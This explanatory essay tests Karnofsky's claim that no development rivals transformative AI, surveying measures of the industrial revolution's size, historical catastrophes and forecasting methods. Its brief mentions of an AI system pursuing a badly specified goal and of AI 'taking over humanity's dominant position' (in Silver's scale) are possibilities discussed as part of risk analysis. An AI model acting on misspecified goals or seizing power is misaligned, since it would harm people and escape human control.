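# Is any other possible development as likely, as near, as large and as uncertain in outcome as transformative AI?

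## What claim is being tested?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term this way in May 2016, in two essays explaining why the organisation was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Other developments could also remake the world, such as very cheap clean energy, mastery of human biology or a terrible pandemic. Part of Karnofsky's case was that he could think of none that seemed as likely to bring so large a change within about 20 years and could also turn out as well or as badly.

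The comparison takes up one sentence of the second essay, and its only support in the first essay is a short closing section. It deserves more checking because, if some other development does match AI, people who want to prepare for the largest changes ahead may be overlooking it.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for unusually effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). It had practical reasons to ask this question in 2016, when it was shorter of senior staff time than of money and Karnofsky proposed to bet more of that time on AI than on any other cause.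 In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that when he came across the idea of AI risk in 2007, he guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry. He later concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, so there was no expert verdict to defer to.

### Two definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought it worth asking of any cause whether anything in it could compare with the most significant developments in history. Usually the answer was no. Even the most ambitious US policy changes that Open Philanthropy had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is far less significant than the industrial revolution. He thought AI might be an exception, so he defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as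 AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

That leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
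- AI systems could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify even if it were useless at most other things. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can do. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the term spread among scholars because it covers AI that transforms society without human-level cognitive abilities.

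Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies by what it *could* do, possibly years before the economy has changed. Open Philanthropy similarly suggested in a later note that developments in AI over a few decades might more or less guarantee an enormous change whose effects come afterwards, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been assured by 1810. A fair comparison has to apply the same standard to other developments. If AI counts as soon as the ability exists, so should a method of rebuilding the human body, even if few people have used it yet.

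According to the same note, Open Philanthropy meant a change larger than the Black Death or the two world wars, by measures that need separate discussion. Most people who read the definition take it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences.

### A 10% chance, and how firmly he held it

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By this he meant that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would end with a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would end with at least 1%. Both figures are lower bounds, so he could have believed the true probability was well above 10%.

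Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was weak. The best survey of researchers he knew of, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, implied a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that people had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with three friends who were young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the core open problems in AI. The list was unpublished, and Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to find the case very convincing.

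Still, he didn't give 10% to every advance he couldn't rule out. He gave a chance of 5% or less to each of two advances that sound more modest: that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and that an extremely effective drug against many cancers would reach the market in the same period. According to a footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's site, these odds exclude cases where AI is the main cause of the advance. Neither advance would be transformative by itself, but he presumably thought a general mastery of human biology was less likely than one very good cancer drug.

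Karnofsky chose 20 years because the funder's philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when it mainly helps a new field grow. He therefore considered something that might arrive in 20 years "urgent" in a sense. If the chance of transformative AI within that period had been negligible, he would still have worked on AI risk, but with lower priority. The period ends in 2036, and more than half of it has passed. The funder, Coefficient Giving, now writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI "may arrive soon".

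### The sentence and its four conditions

In the second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't think of anything else that seemed "equally likely to be comparably transformative on a similar time frame", while also having so large a gap between its "best- and worst-case imaginable outcomes". This sets four conditions for a rival to AI, meaning any development proposed as its match. A rival must be about as likely (likelihood), arrive within about the same period (timing), change the world about as much (size) and have about as wide a range of possible results, from good to bad (spread of outcomes). The comparison test is whether anything meets all four.

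How likely a development is depends on how large it must be and by what date. A probability of "a revolution in energy" means little without both. Somewhat cheaper solar panels are nearly certain by 2036, but energy cheap enough to remake civilisation is less certain. A workable test is to ask how probable each development is by 2036, at a size at least equal to the industrial revolution.

The spread of possible outcomes needs separate treatment from the size of the change, because a large change could be good in nearly all its versions or bad in nearly all of them. Karnofsky expected AI's effects to be mostly positive, including faster science, better medicine and fewer road deaths. His worst cases were misuse and accidents. In misuse, a tyrant or terrorist gains an enormously powerful technology that AI made possible. Karnofsky thought the potential damage from this was "nearly limitless"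 and perhaps permanent. In accidents, a highly capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes.

The word "imagine" in the sentence is too loose, because people can imagine wonderful and terrible versions of almost anything, including a change of government. For the spread condition to separate one development from another, the best and worst cases must be plausible.

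### The rivals he considered

The first essay lists seven kinds of development that struck Karnofsky as strong candidates for being transformative in principle:

- biology advanced enough to give a dramatically better ability to understand and modify the human body or brain;
- extremely cheap, clean energy that can expand to any scale;
- radically better manufacturing, for instance by building objects atom by atom;
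- social science good enough to design institutions that change how people think and live;
- global catastrophes, particularly pandemics and the worst case of climate change;
- dramatic shifts in relations between states;
- dramatic shifts in cultural values.

Karnofsky granted that each of the developments on his list might be large enough, since he included them. He mostly disputed their likelihood. He did not believe that most of them were "much more likely over the next 20 years" than transformative AI. Pandemics were the major exception, and he allowed that political and cultural shifts might be another if the bar for "dramatic" were set low enough. His statement is weaker than the sentence in the second essay, because a development can be just as likely as AI without being *much more* likely. Such a development would meet the likelihood condition, and the claim would then depend on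 its falling short in size or spread.

Karnofsky gave three reasons why AI stood out. First, the field was dynamic and had made striking progress. In a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%, where an error means that none of five guesses is the right label. Second, there was a plausible hypothesis that transformative AI could be reached by further exploring deep learning, a general method of fitting very complex models to data, and adding perhaps one to three breakthroughs of similar breadth. Third, nobody could name a concrete obstacle that clearly stood in the way. None of the open problems on his advisers' list plainly called for decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Growing meat from stem cells, by contrast, involved several known hard steps, some of them slow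 because of lengthy experiments and regulation. Karnofsky thought this combination "fairly unique to AI". He also expected that surprising progress in AI could speed up almost any of the rivals, so they may not really be separate from it.

The third reason is the weakest. A field may have no nameable obstacles because few exist, or because nobody yet understands the goal well enough to say what is missing. Karnofsky himself thought it highly possible that his advisers had missed many core problems. This reason also puts better understood technologies at a disadvantage, since their engineers can list exactly what they still can't do.

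All three reasons also concern how soon AI might arrive and how probable that is, not whether its effects would be larger or more varied than those of, say, a transformed human biology. The second essay argues that AI's outcomes could differ enormously, but does not examine each rival development to show that its outcomes would differ less.

Karnofsky had studied AI more thoroughly than the alternatives when he wrote "I can't think of anything else". He had spent a fair amount of time over the previous year on AI timelines, with technical advisers and a meeting of researchers at Open Philanthropy's offices. For other possible developments, he drew on informal conversations, an online Quora contest that asked how the world might differ in 20 years, and reading that included Vaclav Smil's *Global Catastrophes and Trends* and a report by the US National Intelligence Council. He wrote that there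 were many of these possibilities "we haven't investigated to my satisfaction".

He made a further concession in a footnote to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI risk scored far above most causes on importance, but he did not mean that it stood "entirely alone". He thought that a few other causes, which he did not name, were comparable and that none was more important. The footnote need not contradict the comparison, since a cause can affect enormous numbers of people or animals without involving a transformative development.

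### Why a funder asks the question

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* still describes in much the same way. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others. Tuberculosis, for example, is more neglected than cancer, which kills about eight times as many people but gets roughly 100 times as much research funding. Tractability is how much progress extra money could buy.

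The comparison test concerns only importance. Karnofsky argued separately that AI risk was neglected, since most AI researchers worked on other things, and that useful work was already possible. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

Such a funder reasons by expected value, which is the size of a result multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance is enough to interest it. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of equal cost, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. On paper, they are equally good. Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to AI. He judged that the stakes were so much higher than those of any US policy issue his organisation had taken on that they more than made up for a 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen in time.

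The claim is easier to defend than it may look, because a single rival has to meet all four conditions to refute it. Pandemics may be likelier than transformative AI, but someone would still have to show that a pandemic of the likely kind would change the world as much as industrialisation did. Nearly free energy might have a large enough effect but arrive too late. The claim also stands if one rival matches transformative AI only on likelihood and another only on size.

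For the same reason, a rival that fails the test may still matter more than AI. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the window, and a rival has a 5% chance but three times as much at stake. The rival fails because it is only half as likely, but its expected stakes are 50% higher than AI's (0.05 × 3 = 0.15, compared with 0.10 × 1 = 0.10). A funder that reasons as Open Philanthropy did should therefore care more about the rival.

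## How large must a change be to count as transformative?

Karnofsky set the bar at the agricultural or industrial revolution but did not say how large either was. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) tried to quantify the industrial revolution's impact in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, and presented his results as personal guesses. He concluded that no other change in recorded history came close to the gains in human well-being after about 1800. If he is right, most inventions that people call revolutionary fall well below the bar.

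### Six measures over 3,000 years

Muehlhauser started with a list of things that seemed fundamental to a good life: happiness and a sense of meaning, physical health, wealth, the power to live as one wants, and good relations with other people. He then looked for measures of each that historians had estimated as far back as 1000 BCE, charted them up to 2000 CE, and compared the period before 1760 with the period after 1800. He settled on six:

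- Life expectancy at birth, which combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents in one number.
- Income per person, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) per head, because it tracks people's command over goods and services.
- The share of people in extreme poverty, because an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone earning $50,000 a year.
- Energy capture, meaning the energy each person uses in food, fuel and raw materials. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it.
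- War-making capacity, as a stand-in for technology in general. A society that can bomb the other side of the world within hours can also send goods there within hours, and historians have unusually good records of war.
- The share of people living in democracies, as a rough guide to political freedom.

Global life expectancy seems to have stayed between about 25 and 30 years for most of history, a range of perhaps 5 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level, a change more than seven times as large. For income, Muehlhauser used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices. World income per person fluctuated between 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times until 1800, then rose to 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. The 2000 figure is more than 30 times the highest level reached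 by 1800.

The other measures also turned sharply upward after 1800. The historian Ian Morris, who compiled the figures on energy and war, gave the leading Western power of 2000 a score of 250 for war-making capacity, while no society before 1600 reached 0.2.

These six curves are weaker evidence than six independent studies. Energy, technology and income overlap heavily, and Morris's estimates cover only the most developed regions of East and West at each date. The source for democracy begins in 1800, so Muehlhauser entered zero for all earlier years. He would have preferred to chart the share of people who were not enslaved, but he couldn't find enough data, and he changed his mind several times about how that chart would look. Still, the gaps in income and life expectancy are so wide that the early estimates could be badly wrong without changing the overall pattern.

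### What the measures leave out

Happiness and social life were on Muehlhauser's original list, but he found no usable long-run data on either. He thought it hard to say whether happiness had followed the same path as income. People who live today in conditions like those before industrialisation report much lower well-being than most others do, but people get used to their circumstances, and perhaps most of our ancestors had got used to theirs. He also left out animals, for simplicity.

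The gap matters when comparing AI with other developments. The six measures mostly track wealth and technical power, so a cultural change that made people much kinder or less lonely could improve billions of lives yet score low on all six. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a new machine isn't transformative than that a new set of values isn't.

The definition also names the agricultural revolution, which is an awkward example if the size of a change means how much it improves life. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, guessed that the average person's life became noticeably worse after farming began in about 10,000 BCE. More people then lived in settled societies with powerful leaders, and often with slavery. Violent death rates seem to have been perhaps twice as high in settled societies as among nomads. He found no clear gain to offset this,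 since child mortality and height, a rough sign of nutrition, look much the same before and after. He was tentative about this view. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy at around 20 years, and if he came to trust those figures, he might decide that health had been slowly improving all along.

Farming transformed human life, whether or not it improved the average person's life. It allowed many more people to live in one place and, in time, to build cities and states. The world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7,000 BCE, according to the estimates Karnofsky used. So any measure of a development's size has to include changes in human numbers and power as well as in well-being, including changes for the worse.

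### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

To find out what a transformative change for the worse might look like, Muehlhauser estimated the death tolls of the worst catastrophes in recorded history. He counted only events that lasted about three decades or less and, except for the First World War, killed about 1% or more of the people then alive.

| Event | Years | Share of world population killed |
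|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Fall of the Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% |
| Taiping rebellion, China | 1850–1864 | 1.6% |
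| Mao's rule | 1949–1976 | 1.6% |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 1.4% |
| Stalin's rule | 1928–1953 | 1% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

As far as he could tell, none of these events changed the long-run course of any of his measures, or even of world population. The Second World War killed more people than any other event on the list, but on the population chart it is a small kink in a rising line.

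A catastrophe could also have done unseen damage by preventing an earlier industrial revolution, but Muehlhauser was sceptical. Historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, but they seem to agree that it needed several conditions at once. The ancient Mediterranean had mathematical physics, a working steam engine and a geared astronomical calculator, but did not industrialise. A disaster could have prevented industrialisation only if all the other conditions were already in place. Muehlhauser was equally sceptical of the idea that the Black Death eventually led to industrialisation through the Renaissance and the scientific revolution, calling it a very long chain of speculation.

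History therefore offers no example of a negative transformation and no direct evidence of how many deaths would cause one. Muehlhauser set his threshold by multiplying the worst loss since industrialisation. He treated the First World War and the influenza pandemic as a double catastrophe, because they came close together and the war made the pandemic worse. Together they killed about 4.1% of the world's people without coming close to reversing human progress. He guessed that he should "start to seriously worry" about a loss four times as large, which is 16.4%, and rounded this to 15% to avoid false precision. At the world's 2017 population, that meant about 1.1 billion deaths within three decades.

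He called the choice somewhat arbitrary, and the factor of four is a guess. He started from 4.1% rather than the 10% losses of the Middle Ages because fast modern growth may be easier to disrupt. Before industrialisation, population growth tended to use up any gain in living standards, so a plague had little progress to interrupt, and it often left survivors with more land each.

The Black Death might have been a more direct test of the 15% figure if its death toll were better known. Muehlhauser's 9.7% assumes about 38 million deaths, the geometric mean of a low estimate of 21 million and a high one of 68 million. If the high estimate is right, the plague killed about 17.5% of the world's population, which is above his threshold, and the long-run trends still continued. But this would reassure us only if a modern economy were as resilient as a medieval one, which he doubted.

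The threshold of 15% is the level at which worry should begin. Nobody has shown that losing 15% of the population would undo industrialisation, or that a smaller loss could not. Muehlhauser added that some developments could be transformative with far fewer deaths, such as an authoritarian government coming to rule the whole world.

### A cure for cancer

A universal cure for cancer would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. According to the figures Muehlhauser used, it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less in most other countries, where more people die of something else before they are old enough to get cancer. The gain is small because people spared cancer are often old and soon die of another disease.

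By comparison, life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since industrialisation, nearly 13 times as much. The cure would add even fewer years than the 5 or so by which life expectancy drifted before industrialisation. Muehlhauser expected its economic benefits to be about as modest and its effects on his other measures to be smaller still.

He contrasted the cure with AI able to do most human work, and with preventing a large nuclear war. He thought both would very probably matter vastly more, but he had no precise estimates for either. The example therefore shows that a wonderful invention can fall far short of being transformative, but it leaves open whether AI would qualify. It also suggests that a medical development would have to do more than cure one disease to rival AI. A serious candidate would have to slow ageing itself or change what human bodies and minds can do.

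### Why electricity may not qualify

Electricity changed far more of life than a cancer cure would. Economists call it a general purpose technology, one that starts with much room for improvement, is eventually used almost everywhere for many purposes, and has effects that spill over into other fields. Steam engines, internal combustion engines and computers are also standard examples. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies in 1995 as engines of growth. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts that the benefits of these technologies depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them, so productivity gains can arrive long after the technology does.

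In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone argued that even these technologies usually fall short of an industrial revolution. They began with the idea of practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity today, for instance, would probably cost a catastrophic number of lives. But trivial things can be hard to reverse too, such as the layout of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. So they also asked how broad a change is, meaning how many parts of life it affects, and how extreme, meaning how much it alters them. This gave three levels:

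- Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI would irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity throughout the economy.
- Radically transformative AI would also be extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent. This is the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

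Only the top level matches Karnofsky's bar. Someone who expects AI to be "transformative" at the middle level, as electricity was, may still doubt that it will meet that bar.

Muehlhauser's own income figures complicate the ranking. World income per person rose a little more than threefold between 1800 and 1900, and nearly tenfold between 1900 and 2000, when electricity, engines and computers were spreading. Much of the change his charts show after 1800 therefore came from later technologies. He assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the whole rise, though he thought this "quite plausibly wrong". Most of the curves bent upward between 1800 and 1880, whereas historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to about 1760–1830. He suggested that this lag arose because industry took time to spread to other countries and its benefits took decades to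 reach most people. Longer lives and democracy may also have had causes other than industrialization.

One can still defend ranking electricity lower. The industrial revolution began a period of self-sustaining growth, and electricity helped to continue it. On this view, a transformative development has to change the pace or direction of history. Maintaining the existing pace is not enough, even if that takes many inventions.

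Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical rate. If the historical rate is about 1% a year, roughly what successful economies have managed since industrialising, the bar would be 3–5%. Productivity would then double every 14 to 23 years instead of every 70. This definition is easier to check than a comparison with the 18th century, but it covers only growth. A permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a third of humanity would not meet it.

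No single technology clearly produced the industrial revolution. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed by itself, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concluded that changes on this scale have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps combined with other social factors. They thought AI might be different because it is a general method that gives rise to a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. That description is reasonable, but a fair comparison has to group AI's rivals in the same way. If "AI" covers everything from translation to robots, then "biology" should cover gene editing, drugs against ageing and brain implants together, rather than just one cancer drug.

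### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, a statistician best known for his election forecasts, proposed a simpler ranking in his book *On the Edge* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes it in full and argues with parts of it. Like the Richter scale for earthquakes, it is logarithmic, so each level stands for roughly ten times the impact of the one below. Higher levels are also rarer. The first five cover everything from a passing idea to a leading brand of windscreen wipers, and the rest run as follows:

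| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, disruptive in its own field | Post-it notes at the low end, the video recorder at the high end |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
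| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Karnofsky's threshold falls at about level 9. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the industrial revolution as an example of that level, alongside agriculture and the wheel. It asked specialists where AI would stand on the scale by 2040, and their ratings had risen slightly when the panel answered again in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). But level 9 is a looser standard than Muehlhauser's charts suggest. It includes the wheel and the printing press, although none of his six measures moved much until centuries after people were using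 both. A rival development could therefore reach level 9 and still be far smaller than the industrial revolution.

Another weakness of the scale is that nobody can measure anything with it. One level is supposed to mean a factor of ten, yet Silver put blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s, while Mowshowitz thought it deserved a low 6 at best. Silver put the microwave oven at 6, below blockchain, but Mowshowitz cited an estimate that microwaves had saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time, over twice the market value of all cryptocurrencies. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that the researchers would never use real outcomes to settle the question, because it was "inherently subjective". The scale is still useful for finding out how large a change someone has in mind when they call a technology revolutionary.

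The ranking of nuclear weapons depends on whether one counts possible effects or only actual ones. Silver put them at level 9, though he conceded they were an odd case, because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. He was reasoning from expected value, which gives weight to a catastrophe that has not happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them on their lowest level, because the changes the weapons have actually brought are concentrated in war and international relations.

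Both rankings make sense on their own terms, but Silver's cannot be used to measure size in the comparison with AI. It already includes the chance of a nuclear war, which the comparison considers separately, so that chance would be counted twice. We can avoid this by treating the invention of the bomb as a past event and a large nuclear war as the possible development. We can then estimate how many people such a war would kill and how far it would set back the survivors, and separately estimate how likely it is.

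## How can anyone estimate the likelihood and timing of something unprecedented?

AI, cheap fusion power and drugs against ageing have not yet transformed the world, so forecasters have no record of how often such things happen. Instead, they count loosely similar events, multiply the chances of the required steps, ask experts, or list the remaining obstacles. All of these methods are crude, but for a comparison, using the same method for every candidate matters most, because an error that inflates all the odds alike doesn't change their order.

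### Counting past transformations

Two changes of the required size, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, have happened in about 10,000 years. That rate implies a 0.02% chance per year, or 0.4% for a 20-year window. Counting from 300 years ago instead gives one transformation in 300 years, or about 7% per window. Changing only the start date therefore raises the estimate 17-fold.

Using the long span gives a year in 3000 BCE, when technology hardly changed, the same weight as a year now. The short span begins just before the event being counted, so the resulting rate is bound to be high. Karnofsky mentioned both spans in 2016, mainly to show that such a transition has precedents. He added that each revolution sped up innovation and so arguably made another one more likely.

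In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, weighted each year by the technological progress made in it. With that weighting, two transformations in all of history imply a chance of roughly 1 in 130 of another in any given modern year. Over 20 years, that compounds to 14%, or 1 − (129/130)²⁰.

This 14% covers every possible cause, so it gives no reason to think AI is more likely than biology or new manufacturing. It does limit the combined probability a forecaster can reasonably give them. If a forecaster gives five unrelated developments a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one arrives in the window is 41%, about three times the estimate from the weighted history.

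### Davidson's prior

To estimate the odds of a single technology, Davidson asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that nobody has built it yet.

One method uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). By 2020 researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance of success was 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But in 1956, when research began, the same rule would have given implausibly high chances of AGI, 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years.

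Davidson therefore lowered the starting probability. If it is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* years without success becomes 1/(*N* + *n*). With *N* at 300, the yearly chance in 2020 was 1 in 364, which gives 4% by 2036. The result depends most on *N*, which he chose by analogy. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, after a median of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successes. He also used mathematics, where researchers settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He treated his figure of 1 in 130 for transformations of any kind as an upper limit. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the starting probability and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

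Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring effort towards AGI. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they used were growing so fast that the next few years would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Measuring effort by researchers or computing power instead of years raised the estimated odds two- to fourfold. Davidson's final combined estimate, which allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

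The model leaves out how close researchers are to succeeding, which many people would consider the best evidence. It also takes almost no account of what they are trying to build, so any technology that a serious field has pursued for a few decades gets similar odds. AI gets higher odds only because effort on it has grown so quickly. Davidson recognized that if scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, a high starting probability for each would predict too many arrivals. He expected fewer than one every 20 years, which was part of his reason for keeping the starting probability below 1/100.

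### Growth without a named cause

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson looked only at how fast the world economy grows. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once that period is fully under way. Growth became more than 100 times faster at each transition. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks, and Hanson thought it likely within a century.

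The dates are much less reliable than the speeds. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry stayed almost the same, but the date when industry comes to dominate moved from 2020 to 2060.

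There are other reasons for caution. The model is based on two jumps, and the early output figures are population estimates converted into income. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson's explanation for the gap was that the shift from farming to industry was slow and still unfinished.

Hanson mentioned computers that replace human labour and mature nanotechnology as possible causes of the next period, but his fit doesn't depend on either. Someone who trusts the fit therefore has a reason to expect some transformation this century, but no particular reason to think it will come from AI.

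### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and arrived at 0.4%. They entered the paper in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, so neither was a sceptic about the field.

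| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running them costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
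| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five possible derailments cut that to 0.4%. The lowest probability for any single step, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged current hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected no more than a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. Software might need far less computing power than a brain uses, or far more.

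They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their typical step has a probability of about 58%. The product would be 2% if each step were 68% likely, and 11% if each were 80% likely, so modest pessimism about each of the ten steps looks like near-certainty that the outcome won't happen.

Critics of multiplying probabilities in this way usually say that the steps are correlated. If cheap AGI existed, for instance, investors would pour money into chip factories, so success at one step should raise the odds of the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had allowed for this by assuming much faster construction than today's, along with higher risks of regulation and war. They also answered the charge that they had ignored other routes, saying that their steps were generic enough to cover almost any route. Both answers are reasonable, but it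 is hard to imagine a world in which four astonishing things have already happened and then estimate the odds of the next. If the estimate for each step is even slightly too low, the errors compound when the estimates are multiplied.

The definition probably matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and to be doing it at scale by 2043. One of Karnofsky's descriptions requires only that AI *could* do everything human scientists do in developing a transformative technology. AI could meet that description at any price, without mass production of chips, and with only the robots needed for laboratory work. If the steps for cost, chips and robots are removed from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, their remaining probabilities multiply to 9%, close to Karnofsky's 10%.

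Events since 2023 have only partly tested the estimate. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development, but most of the forecast period is still to come. Software has advanced a great deal, but even if both software steps were certain, the estimate would rise only to 1.7%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on costs, robots and factories. The probability given to the cost step looks the most open to challenge, because machines already translate documents and write routine code for far less than $25 per hour of human work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that doing nearly all work at that cost is much harder. They had said in advance that neither language models as good as people at reading and writing nor self-driving vehicles would be enough.

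A war or a depression would delay fusion power or a cure for ageing as well as AI, so the risk of either mostly cancels out when comparing AI with a rival. But a rival broken into three steps will look more likely than AI broken into ten, even if the two developments are equally hard to achieve.

### Asking experts

Surveys are quick and cover many people, but Karnofsky had reservations beyond his worry that respondents answer off the cuff. People who agree to answer questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would make their dates too early. They may also project past progress forward without accounting for how fast their field is growing, which would make their dates too late. He thought the errors in both directions were large.

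Experts' enthusiasm for their own fields is a particular problem when comparing forecasts across fields. If AI researchers estimate the odds for AI and fusion physicists estimate the odds for fusion, the difference may mostly reflect which group is more enthusiastic. A single panel that judges every candidate avoids this problem, but its members will know little about most of the candidates.

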